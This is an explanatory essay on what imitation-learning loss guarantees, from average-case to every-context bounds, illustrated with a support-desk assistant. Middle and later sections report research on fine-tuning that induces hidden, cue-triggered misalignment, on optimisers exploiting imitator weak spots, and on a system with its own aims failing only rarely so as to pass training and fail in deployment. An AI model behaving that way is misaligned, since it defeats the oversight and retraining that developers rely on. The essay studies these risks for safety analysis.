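# Average-case and every-context guarantees for systems trained to imitate people

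## What does an imitator's training loss measure?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of what a person, or some other expert, did. The records replace written rules for the task and a score for good performance. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict what the person did from the situation they faced. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is also behaviour cloning, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

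Imitation is appealing for safety because if a careful person seldom does harm, a system that acts as the person would should seldom do harm either. How far this holds depends on what "acts as the person would" means. Training ensures at most that the system's behavior is close to the person's on average over the kinds of situation in the training records. Staying close in every situation, including rare ones and those an attacker designs, is a much stronger property and requires further assumptions.

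### The support desk

Customer support is an everyday example. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, some of whom gained access to an assistant that reads the chat and suggests replies. The assistant's developers took a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, and trained it further on a large set of past chats, with a flag on those handled by the company's top performers. The system was more than an imitator, because the developers also trained it to favour empathetic and professional replies, a human agent decided what to send, and the software made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. A better example is a simpler assistant that learns only from one support worker's past chats and then sends its own replies.

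The support worker is the *demonstrator* and the assistant is the *imitator*. A *context* is everything the imitator sees before it acts, which here means the whole chat so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who can't track an employee's hours during business trips. If the customer has already mentioned owning the premium version, something is broken and the agent should look for the fault. If the customer has the standard version, the feature is missing and the agent should suggest an upgrade. The last message is the same in both cases, but the right reply depends on the earlier ones, so these are two contexts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses the broadest possible context, the entire history of actions and observations.

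A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each context. We need probabilities because the worker does not answer the same message the same way every time. Write p(a|x) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in context x, and q(a|x) for the imitator's probability. The *training distribution*, ρ, is the probability distribution from which the training contexts come. Here it reflects whatever this company's customers happened to bring to this worker, so forgotten passwords make up a good part of it and messages from thieves posing as customers are very rare.

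### From the loss to an average

For each record, in which the worker took action a in context x, the imitator's penalty is ln[1/q(a|x)], known as the log loss or cross-entropy loss. If the imitator gave the worker's reply a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. A language model writes a reply word by word, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the penalty for the reply is the sum of the penalties for its words. We can equally treat each word as an action, with the chat and the words so far as its context.

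Now fix a context and average the penalty over the actions the worker might take there:

Σₐ p(a|x) ln[1/q(a|x)]

Since 1/q equals (1/p) × (p/q), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, this splits in two:

Σₐ p(a|x) ln[1/p(a|x)] + Σₐ p(a|x) ln[p(a|x)/q(a|x)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the demonstrator's policy in that context, H(x). It measures how unpredictable the worker is and equals zero if she always does the same thing. The right-hand sum is the *KL divergence* from demonstrator to imitator, KL(x). Averaging over contexts drawn from ρ gives the expected loss:

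L(q) = Eₓ[H(x)] + Eₓ[KL(x)]

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) goes through the same steps for fine-tuning language models. Training can change only q, which occurs only in the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only where the two policies agree. So the lowest possible loss is the worker's average entropy, and any excess equals the average KL divergence.

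The raw loss is therefore hard to interpret. A loss of 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) might come from a perfect copy of a slightly variable worker or from a poor copy of a perfectly predictable one, and nobody observes the worker's entropy directly. Perplexity, a common measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per word, so it has the same ambiguity.

The weights in the average matter more for safety. Each context counts in proportion to its probability under ρ. A context that turns up once in a million chats contributes a millionth of its divergence, and one that never turns up contributes nothing, whatever the imitator would do in it. An imitator can therefore make gross errors in a small share of contexts and still have a tiny average divergence.

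### Three distances

In one example context, a customer who has failed the identity check asks for a password reset. The only possible actions are to refuse or to reset the password anyway. The worker resets it 1 time in 100, and the imitator resets it 5 times in 100.

The KL divergence from worker to imitator is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.0247 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.0413 nats.

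The *total variation distance*, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. It also equals the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any one event, which makes it useful for questions about harm.

The *squared Hellinger distance* is one minus a sum over outcomes, where each term is the square root of the product of the outcome's two probabilities. Here it is 1 − (√(0.01 × 0.05) + √(0.99 × 0.95)) = 0.0078. Foster and colleagues define it as twice this quantity, so their constants halve when converted to this definition.

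KL divergence penalizes two kinds of mistake very unequally. If the worker sometimes does something to which the imitator gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite. The opposite mistake adds much less. For example, if the worker never resets a password after a failed check and the imitator does so 5% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call the outcome of such training "mode covering", meaning that the learned policy spreads over everything the demonstrator does. The policy may also do things the demonstrator would never do, and the log loss penalizes these fairly lightly.

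Pinsker's inequality links the first two distances:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For the password request, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.111, while the true distance is 0.04, so the inequality can be quite loose. At 2 nats the bound reaches one and rules nothing out, because total variation distance never exceeds one. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead gives a bound of √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below one for any finite divergence. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats, and competent imitators have average divergences far below that. The corresponding inequality for the squared Hellinger distance is TV ≤ √(2 × Hellinger²).

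### How closeness transfers safety

Let B be the set of harmful actions in context x. Total variation distance limits the difference in probability for every event, and "the action is in B" is an event. Hence

q(B|x) ≤ p(B|x) + TV(x)

The imitator's chance of doing harm is at most the demonstrator's plus the TV distance between them in that context. In the password example the two sides are equal, 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.04, so no better bound in terms of TV alone exists. The inequality holds for every set of actions B at once, so nobody has to specify B beforehand, and it covers harms that no one at the company has thought of. This is an advantage of imitation over training against a list of prohibited acts. However, the bound still includes the demonstrator's own chance of doing harm, so an imitator of a careless worker may be just as careless.

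To get the averaged version, average both sides over ρ, replace TV by Pinsker's bound, and use the fact that an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average:

Eₓ[q(B|x)] ≤ Eₓ[p(B|x)] + √(½ Eₓ[KL(x)])

The quantity under the root is half the excess training loss, measured on the true distribution. Suppose the worker does something harmful in one chat in a thousand and the excess loss, which is the average KL divergence, is 0.0002 nats. The extra term is then √0.0001 = 0.01, so even with a loss this small, the imitator's harm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 0.011, eleven times the worker's.

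Much of the bound's looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loose when harm is rare. Grouping actions into harmful and harmless, then pooling all contexts, can never raise the KL divergence. The KL divergence between the worker's and the imitator's overall harm rates, treated as two-outcome distributions, is therefore at most 0.0002 nats. If the worker's harm rate is 0.001, the imitator's can be at most about 0.0018. If the worker never does the harmful thing, the imitator's average harm rate is at most the average KL divergence, with no square root. The square-root bound is still convenient when the worker's harm rate is unknown.

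All these averages are over contexts drawn from ρ. Once the assistant runs a conversation on its own, its replies influence what the customer writes next, so error over whole conversations has to be worked out separately.

### Training error, true error and realizability

Nobody can compute L(q), because nobody knows all of ρ or the worker's exact probabilities. Training instead minimises the average penalty over n recorded examples, which can be very different from L(q). A large enough model could memorise every chat in the records and give the worker's actual reply probability one. Its training loss would be zero, even though L(q) can't be lower than the entropy of the worker's replies, which is above zero if she varies them. Its loss on new chats could be anything, even infinite. Developers therefore hold some records back from training and measure the loss on those, which gives an unbiased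 estimate of L(q), though L(q) is itself only an average over chats.

Theory can bound the true error without held-out data, under an assumption called *realizability*: the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers. Foster and colleagues take a finite class of N policies that contains the demonstrator's, and let the learner pick the one with the lowest log loss on n independent demonstrations. For single-step tasks like this one their result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

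Eₓ[Hellinger²(x)] ≤ ln(N/δ)/n

The guarantee uses Hellinger distance because the log loss has no upper limit. If the person sometimes takes an action to which the imitator gives probability zero, the average KL divergence is infinite, however rare the action is, and a finite sample may never contain it. For this reason, an earlier guarantee in KL divergence, by Tiapkin and colleagues, needed a minimum on the action probabilities.

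With three million chats, as many as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had in their data, δ = 1% and a million candidate policies, the average squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.000006 and the average total variation distance at most 0.0035. But a million policies is a very small class, since twenty bits are enough to specify one. If specifying a policy takes a million bits, which is still tiny compared with a modern language model, the bound on average squared Hellinger distance rises to 0.23 and the bound on average total variation to 0.68, which is close to no guarantee. Finer measures of class size give better bounds for simple families of policies. For large neural networks, though, the evidence that the true error is small comes mostly from held-out records.

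Realizability can also fail, such as when the assistant reads only the customer's latest message. In the business-trip example, it then can't tell premium customers from standard ones, and if the two are equally common, the best it can do is suggest the upgrade half the time. Its total variation distance from the worker is 0.5 in every such chat, and more data will not help. The general theorem of Foster and colleagues covers such cases by adding a term for the gap between the demonstrator and the best policy in the class. This term does not shrink as n grows. Another term covers optimisers that don't reach the lowest training loss. Zeng and colleagues note that exact minimisation is infeasible for non-convex policy classes, which include neural networks, and say they know of no studies of how the resulting error affects performance.

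Choosing a very large class of policies makes the realizability assumption nearly harmless. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator's policy belongs to some countable set, such as the set of all programs that compute a policy.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Guarantees for imitators differ in which contexts they cover. In the table, ε is the permitted distance. By the transfer argument, the imitator's rate of harm can exceed the demonstrator's by at most ε.

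| Guarantee | Condition | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| On average | The mean of TV(x) over ρ is at most ε | Over many ordinary chats, the assistant's harm rate exceeds the worker's by at most ε |
| On all but a small share of contexts | TV(x) is at most ε except on contexts with total probability η under ρ | The same holds within each kind of chat, apart from a fraction η about which nothing is known |
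| On every distribution in a stated family | The mean of TV(x) is at most ε under each distribution in the family | The average still holds when tax season changes the mix of questions |
| In every context | TV(x) is at most ε for every x | The bound holds even for a message that a fraudster has drafted |

A bound in every context, also called a uniform bound, implies all the others. A bound over a family of distributions is stronger when the family is wider. One natural choice is the family of all distributions that make no context more than, say, ten times as likely as in training. That factor is called the *coverage ratio*. If the family includes, for every context, a distribution concentrated on that context alone, then a bound over the family is a bound in every context.

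The log loss and the theorem of Foster and colleagues both give the guarantee on average. That may be enough for a company whose customers next year resemble last year's. But a fraudster doesn't draw his messages from ρ. He can keep rewording his request until the assistant resets the password, and only the guarantee in the last row of the table limits his chance of success.

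## How much harm can hide behind a small average error?

A fraudster needs only one context in which the imitator behaves badly. A small average divergence limits how common such contexts can be and how badly the imitator can behave in a context of a given probability, but both limits are weak for rare contexts.

### How many contexts can be bad

If the average KL divergence is e, then for any positive threshold t, the contexts with a divergence of t or more have a total probability of at most e/t. This is because those contexts contribute at least t times their total probability to the average, and no context contributes less than zero. This bound is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative.

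In one of the examples above, the support desk's excess loss was 0.0002 nats. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of chats can then have a divergence of 0.02 nats or more, and in the remaining 99%, Pinsker's inequality keeps the total variation distance below 0.1. So a guarantee on average always implies a guarantee on all but a small share of contexts. But Markov's inequality doesn't identify the chats in that 1%, which could be the ones about refunds and passwords.

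The average alone can't give a tighter limit than Markov's inequality does. An imitator that copies the worker perfectly in 9,999 chats out of 10,000, and has a divergence of 2 nats in the other one, averages 0.0002 nats. For that average, Markov's inequality allows a divergence of 2 nats or more in at most 1 chat in 10,000, so this imitator reaches the limit.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for single actions. When a context is drawn from ρ and the demonstrator acts in it, the chance that the imitator's probability for that action is N or more times too low is at most e/(ln N − 1), for any N above 2.72. With an average error e of 0.0002 nats and N = 1,000, the bound is about 34 actions in a million. The paper also shows that some pairs of policies come close to this limit.

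In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the average KL divergence fell steadily during training while the share of badly underrated actions sometimes rose, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the worst errors are becoming rarer. When they made the sequences longer, the KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but the share of badly underrated actions did not, which left the bound far too pessimistic. Real imitators may well make severe errors less often than the bound allows, but their average loss can't establish that.

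### How bad one context can be

Now take a single context and write p, with no brackets after it, for its probability under ρ. It adds p × KL(x) to the average, and no other context can subtract anything, so

KL(x) ≤ e/p

Suppose the worker always does the same thing in this context. The divergence is then ln(1/q), where q is the imitator's probability of that one right action, and the bound becomes

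q ≥ exp(−e/p)

An imitator that is perfect everywhere else can sit exactly on this bound.

For example, suppose that one chat in a million contains a certain forged letter, in which the customer's employer seems to vouch for him. When the letter appears, the worker always refuses to reset the password, but the imitator refuses with a probability of only one in a million, so it almost always resets the password. The divergence in this context is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, but because the letter is so rare, it adds only 0.000014 nats to the loss. A loss of 0.08 nats would become 0.080014.

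The same average of 0.000014 nats gives much better protection in more common contexts. The table assumes that all of the divergence occurs in one context, where the worker has only one action.

| Probability of the context (p) | Largest possible chance of error in it | Errors in 100 million ordinary chats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14% | 1,381 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 1,372 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 1,290 |
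| 1 in 100,000 | 75% | 749 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 100 |

The guarantee weakens as p falls towards e. When p = e, the imitator's chance of taking the right action may be as low as exp(−1), or 37%, and when p = e/10 it may be less than one in 20,000. If the worker varies what she does, Pinsker's inequality implies that the imitator's chance of harm exceeds hers by at most √(e/(2p)), a limit that also becomes useless at around p = e.

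More data lowers the average error, but a guarantee about a rare context takes a lot of data. With three million chats and a million candidate policies, the theorem of Foster and colleagues limited the average squared Hellinger distance to 0.000006. The e/p bound applies to this distance too, so dividing by the forged letter's frequency, one in a million, gives a limit of 6. Since the distance can't exceed one anyway, the theorem guarantees nothing about the letter. To guarantee a 99% chance of refusal, the company would need about 3.7 billion chats, in which the letter would appear about 3,700 times.

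### Contexts that training never reaches

The loss does not constrain what the imitator does in contexts of probability zero, and most individual contexts in a language task have zero or near-zero probability. Few long chats repeat an earlier one word for word, so nearly every chat has a probability far below any e that training could achieve.

The bound is more useful for groups of chats. If customers fail the identity check in one in a thousand chats, the average divergence within that group is at most 1,000e. If e is 0.000014 nats and the worker always refuses to reset the password in these chats, the imitator wrongly resets it in at most 1.4% of them. But this is again an average, over the ways customers who fail the check usually write, so one particular wording could still succeed every time.

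An imitator's behaviour outside its training contexts depends on how it generalises, and a few cues can change that behaviour a good deal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it questions unrelated to recipes, each in a plain and a sea-themed version. The model never gave a harmful answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. For a remark about boredom, the rate rose from zero on a road trip to 8.7% on a fishing trip. The model also did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

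In another of their experiments, the training data mixed computer code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was also told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With that same instruction, the rate was 22% even when only a fifth of the data was flawed code.

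Some of these demonstrations were harmful, so a faithful imitator would also have written some poisonous recipes and flawed code. But Dubiński and colleagues judge the harmful answers to be worse than anything in the training data. The questions that prompted these answers resembled the harmful examples only in a cue, such as a sea theme or a code format. None of these questions appeared in the training data, so the training loss did not directly constrain the answers.

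### Repeated errors

Over 100 million ordinary chats, the forged letter turns up about 100 times, and the imitator makes about 100 errors where the worker would have made none. If a fraudster discovers the letter and sends it 100 million times, the imitator refuses about 100 times and wrongly resets the password the other 99,999,900 times. The imitator's policy and its average divergence over ρ are the same in both cases. The average-case guarantee still holds over ρ, but the chats that the company receives no longer follow that distribution.

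A search for high reward may also act as an adversary, finding an imitator's weak spots without anyone intending it. Developers often train a language model further to earn a reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from an imitator to keep it acting roughly as people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the optimiser can then exploit far-fetched possibilities that the imitator cannot confidently rule out.

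The number of acts matters even if nobody is searching. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk in large deployments. This applies even to a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Suppose the worker makes a certain disastrous mistake once in ten million chats. If she handles 50,000 chats in her career, the chance that she ever makes it is 0.5%. An assistant with exactly her policy that handles 100 million chats will make it about ten times. Her rate per chat is the right baseline for judging the imitation, but a rate that is tolerable in one person may not be tolerable in an assistant that handles so many more chats.

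### When an average is enough

An average guarantee is worth most where no single act can do much damage. Let M be the most harm that one act can do. In any context, the expected harm under two policies can differ by at most M times the total variation distance between them. Averaging over ρ gives

expected extra harm per act ≤ M × Eₓ[TV(x)]

Suppose a wrongful reset costs the company at most $500, including full compensation for the customer. In the forged-letter example, the average total variation distance is about one in a million, so the extra cost is at most about $0.0005 per chat. Over 100 million chats, that comes to about $50,000, which a company could reasonably accept.

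The formula works only if M is finite. Suppose the imitator, with probability α, does something that the worker never does and that causes harm H. The KL divergence rises by only about α, while the expected harm rises by αH. If α is one in a million and H is $1 billion, the expected harm rises by $1,000 per chat, while the divergence rises by about a millionth of a nat. If H has no upper limit, any positive divergence, however small, allows arbitrarily large expected harm.

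Putting the imitator first in the KL divergence helps, because the divergence is then infinite if the imitator ever does something the worker never does, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this direction because developers use it as a penalty in reward training. They prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. Their construction puts a probability of c/t on values above t, which raises the mean by about c or more, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. For light-tailed quantities, a small divergence does keep the mean close to the original. So if the harm the worker causes is heavy-tailed, as it might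 be if her rare mistakes are sometimes ruinous, a small divergence in this direction does not limit the imitator's expected harm either.

### Low stakes and retraining

A finite M does not by itself limit the company's total loss to the fraudster, since each of his chats can cost it up to $500. But suppose the worker reviews the assistant's chats every evening and the company retrains the assistant overnight on her corrections. If the fraudster can start at most 1,000 chats a day and one night's retraining fixes the mistake he exploits, he costs the company at most $500,000.

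In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argues that the developer then doesn't need to foresee tricky contexts, because when the contexts change, the system does badly only until it is retrained, and the losses in the meantime are small.

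Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let M be the most that any one decision can change expected utility if the system acts well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before new data takes effect. Christiano aims to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that acted well throughout, within a constant times Mk√T. If the system makes 10,000 times as many decisions, this limit grows only 100-fold, so the average shortfall allowed per decision falls to a hundredth of its earlier value.

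The argument for the bound works by replacing a good model's decisions with the real model's, one at a time. In the first run, the good model makes every decision. In the next, the real model makes the first decision and the good model makes the rest, then the real model makes the first two, and so on. Each swap adds a loss of at most M, and these losses add up to the total shortfall. Retraining on real decisions reduces these same losses. If the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, standard results on gradient descent show that the sum is at most on the order of √T. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, so for them the argument is only heuristic. Christiano replies that if training has difficulty finding the best model, this also handicaps the good model used for comparison.

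An imitator acts well when it acts as the demonstrator would, and it can be retrained on her choices in the contexts that actually came up. This is a fairly strong case for accepting average guarantees. Firms manage employees in much the same way, tolerating some mistakes and correcting them without demanding proof that they will act correctly in every possible situation.

The argument assumes that nobody, including the system itself, can corrupt the retraining or seize control faster than retraining works. It also assumes that the corrections are right. Christiano points out that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong if things deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. At the support desk, the fraud continues if the worker who reads the chats also believes the forged letter.

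Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would require for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The system is trained by debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer before a judge, but its guarantee, like an imitator's, is an average one, that it errs in at most a share ε′ of cases. Their bound on the total shortfall is of the order of Mk√T + Mε′T. The second term grows in proportion to T, the number of decisions, because retraining doesn't correct errors that the training signal fails to catch.

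Buhl and colleagues can't tell how bad the uncaught errors are, so they assume the system uses each one to do as much harm as it can. Safety then depends on how many bad acts it takes to cause a disaster. If one run involves 10,000 acts and the error rate is one in a thousand, there will be about ten bad acts. This is reassuring if sabotage takes a hundred, provided the system can't accumulate errors across runs. The resets are meant to prevent that. If sabotage takes only one bad act, this error rate is far too high.

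### Acts that cannot be undone

In a high-stakes setting, a few acts can do irreparable harm. M is then as large as everything at stake, and the limit of Mk√T gives no useful guarantee even if the developer retrains after every decision. Retraining corrects a system only after it has made a mistake, so it can't prevent the first one, which may be irreparable. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings and say that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in them. One remedy they suggest, which they call only partial, is to generate many candidate acts and check them before carrying any out.

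A system with aims of its own could also exploit the difference in scale between training and deployment. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who worked on adversarial training at Redwood Research, explained that such a system could fail at random, rarely enough that it probably won't fail in training but probably will at some point in deployment. At one failure in ten million acts, for instance, a training run of 100,000 acts has a 99% chance of containing no failures, while 100 million acts in deployment would contain about ten.

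Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) proposes giving a system two scores in such settings: its probability of ever causing a catastrophe, and its total reward if it causes none. A catastrophe here is an event too bad to allow even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Keeping the scores separate prevents a large number of slightly better chats from making up for a disaster, as they can in an average.

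In this model, the developer has a judge who can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and say whether it is catastrophic. The developer can consult the judge only in training, because there is no time to ask in deployment. With unlimited access to the judge, a simple procedure would work. Before each episode, the developer would run the system in every possible environment, add any catastrophic record to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none is left. But twenty customer messages with 1,000 possible wordings each make 10⁶⁰ different conversations, which is too many to run. Adversarial training instead uses a learned adversary to look for failures, and whether that search can be good enough is a question about testing.

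The post also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader objected that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments produce a catastrophe no matter how the system acts. The judge must therefore either assess the system's decisions or consider only a limited range of environments. Using the demonstrator as the baseline avoids much of this difficulty, because a catastrophe that happens no matter who is acting doesn't make the imitator worse than the demonstrator.

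Cohen and colleagues use the same baseline to argue that a theory of imitation should not assume any limit on losses. People tolerate events with a one-in-ten chance, but they keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%. An event that a person allows only once in a billion times may therefore be far worse than one she allows once in a hundred, and her reason for never allowing an event may be arbitrarily strong. So a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%.

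The usual distances barely reflect this. Both changes have a total variation distance of about 0.01. The KL divergence with the demonstrator first is 0.003 nats for the first change and 0.010 for the second. The difference is large only with the imitator first, where the divergence is 0.004 nats for the first change and 0.151 for the second. Cohen and colleagues bound the divergence in this direction for the imitator they design.

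They also note that earlier formal work on imitation let the environment restart, as if a driving system got a new car after every crash. In their setting the environment never restarts, so the system has "only one car to burn". A sales representative who offends a potential client can't start the relationship afresh either, and no simulation could prepare an imitator for everything clients might want.

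An average guarantee can still protect against an irreversible act if the average error is small enough. Suppose the worker never commits the act, and the company wants to keep the chance that the assistant ever commits it below 1% over 100 million chats. The assistant's average rate must then be at most one in ten billion. An average KL divergence of 0.0000000001 nats would ensure this. To guarantee the same rate using the theorem of Foster and colleagues, the company would need about 370 billion demonstrations, even with only a million candidate policies. This calculation covers only chats drawn from ρ, so it doesn't rule out a fraudster triggering the act by sending the forged letter once.

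## What changes when the imitator's own actions bring about its contexts?

The training loss averages over chats the worker conducted. When the assistant replies on its own, each new context includes its earlier replies and the customer's reactions to them. The assistant therefore meets contexts at different frequencies than in the records, including some the worker would never have brought about.

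### How one slip leads to more

Suppose a chat takes T replies and the worker always gives the one right reply. If the assistant has made no mistake so far in a chat, it gets the next reply wrong with probability ε. In one chat, it tells a customer with the standard version to open a menu that only the premium version has. The customer can't find the menu and complains, and no recorded chat looks like this. In the worst case, the assistant then gets every remaining reply wrong too. Its average error under ρ is still ε, because chats that contain a mistake have probability zero under ρ.

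Reply number t is wrong if the first mistake came at or before it, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, or roughly tε. Adding these probabilities over a chat of T replies gives an average of about T²ε/2 wrong replies, as long as Tε is small. With ε = 0.001, a chat of 20 replies contains 0.21 wrong ones on average, and a chat ten times as long contains 18.8, about ninety times as many. If the assistant could recover at once from each mistake, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.2.

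Researchers call this *compounding error*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the imitator's extra cost that grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of actions in an episode. If each action has a cost of at most 1, the bound is T²ε. The proof is short for a demonstrator who never varies. The first mistake comes in a chat with no earlier mistakes, where training limits the average error rate to ε, so the chance of any mistake in T replies is at most Tε. A mistake then adds at most T to the total cost. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast, so removing the square requires further assumptions.

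### Labels for the imitator's own contexts

One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what she would do in the contexts the imitator reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developers train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it act, and the demonstrator labels each context it reaches with the action she would have taken. They add these labeled contexts to the earlier data, retrain on everything, and repeat. At the support desk, the worker would read the assistant's chats and write the reply she would have sent at each point, including the point where the customer can't find the menu.

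In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space. An imitator that learned only from the person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator trained only on the program's play often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger's data included those moments, and its imitator learned to get past them. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where earlier guesses made up only a small part of each new context. DAgger raised the share of correctly recognized characters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

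In theory, DAgger's advantage depends on whether the demonstrator could repair the imitator's mistakes. Let u be the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. If ε is now the average error over the contexts the imitator reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. The proof replaces the demonstrator's actions with the imitator's, one at a time, as in Christiano's argument about low stakes. A task is *recoverable* if u is small and doesn't grow with T. Sending a customer to the wrong menu is recoverable, since the worker could apologise and name the right one, but resetting a password for a thief may not be. If u is as large as T, the bound is T²ε again.

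The guarantee also assumes that some policy available to the learner does well on all the contexts collected, and it requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T. During those rounds, the developers have to let an imperfect imitator act. The game put a kart back on the track when it fell off, but a company that tests a half-trained assistant on real fraudsters can't reset the situation after a mistake.

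### Whole conversations as single examples

These results suggested that the number of demonstrations plain behaviour cloning needs grows with T², but Foster and colleagues showed that with the log loss it often doesn't. They treat a whole *trajectory*, meaning all the contexts and actions of one episode, as a single example.

The simplest case is one where the worker and every candidate policy always give the same reply to the same conversation. Suppose a candidate departs from the worker at least once in a share s of chats. The chance that it matches the worker in all n recorded chats is (1 − s)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−sn). With N candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad matches every recorded chat is at most N × exp(−sn), which equals δ when s = ln(N/δ)/n. By realizability, at least one candidate fits every chat, so training picks one that does. With probability at least 1 −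 δ, this candidate departs from the worker in at most a share ln(N/δ)/n of chats. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the chats. The share is the same when the assistant conducts the chats, because the two policies produce identical chats until the first departure.

The general theorem allows for variation. Write P for the distribution of whole chats that the worker conducts, and Q for the distribution when the assistant conducts them. If the worker's policy is among the N candidates and the learner picks the one with the lowest log loss on n independent chats, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

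Hellinger²(P, Q) ≤ ln(N/δ)/n

This bound has the same right-hand side as the bound for single replies, but it limits the distance between entire conversations rather than the average distance in one context. The proof relies on the log losses of the replies adding up to the log loss of the whole conversation. Choosing the policy with the lowest loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of P, for which such bounds are standard.

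The log loss helps, for example, by ruling out the assistant that slips once in a thousand replies. On 100,000 recorded chats of 20 replies each, that assistant's total loss is about 2,000 nats higher than that of the worker's own policy, so training that finds the lowest loss would never produce it.

With 100,000 chats, a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 18.4/100,000, or 0.000184. The total variation distance is at most √(2 × 0.000184) = 0.019. So the assistant's chance of doing something harmful anywhere in a chat exceeds the worker's by at most 1.9 percentage points, however many replies the chat has. For rare harms, the Hellinger distance gives a tighter limit. Sorting chats into harmful and harmless can't increase the distance, so the square root of the assistant's harm rate exceeds the square root of the worker's by at most 0.019. If the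 worker does harm in one chat in 1,000, the assistant does so in at most 2.6 in 1,000.

Foster and colleagues also bound the expected extra cost. If the total cost of a chat can vary by at most R and the worker never varies her replies, the bound is 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. If one wrongful reset is all that matters, R is fixed and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the chat. If every reply can cost up to 1, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T², as in the older analysis. If the worker varies her replies, the bound can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. No method can do better in general, even one that may ask her about the contexts it brings about.

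The bound is independent of T only under certain conditions. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step of the chat, ln N grows with T and the quadratic dependence on T returns. Language models avoid this because they use the same weights at every step. Realizability is the more important condition. If even the best available policy gets a share ε of replies wrong, the imitator can again fall short of the people it imitates by an amount of order RTε. As with single replies, the bound is useless at this sample size if the policy takes a million bits to specify.

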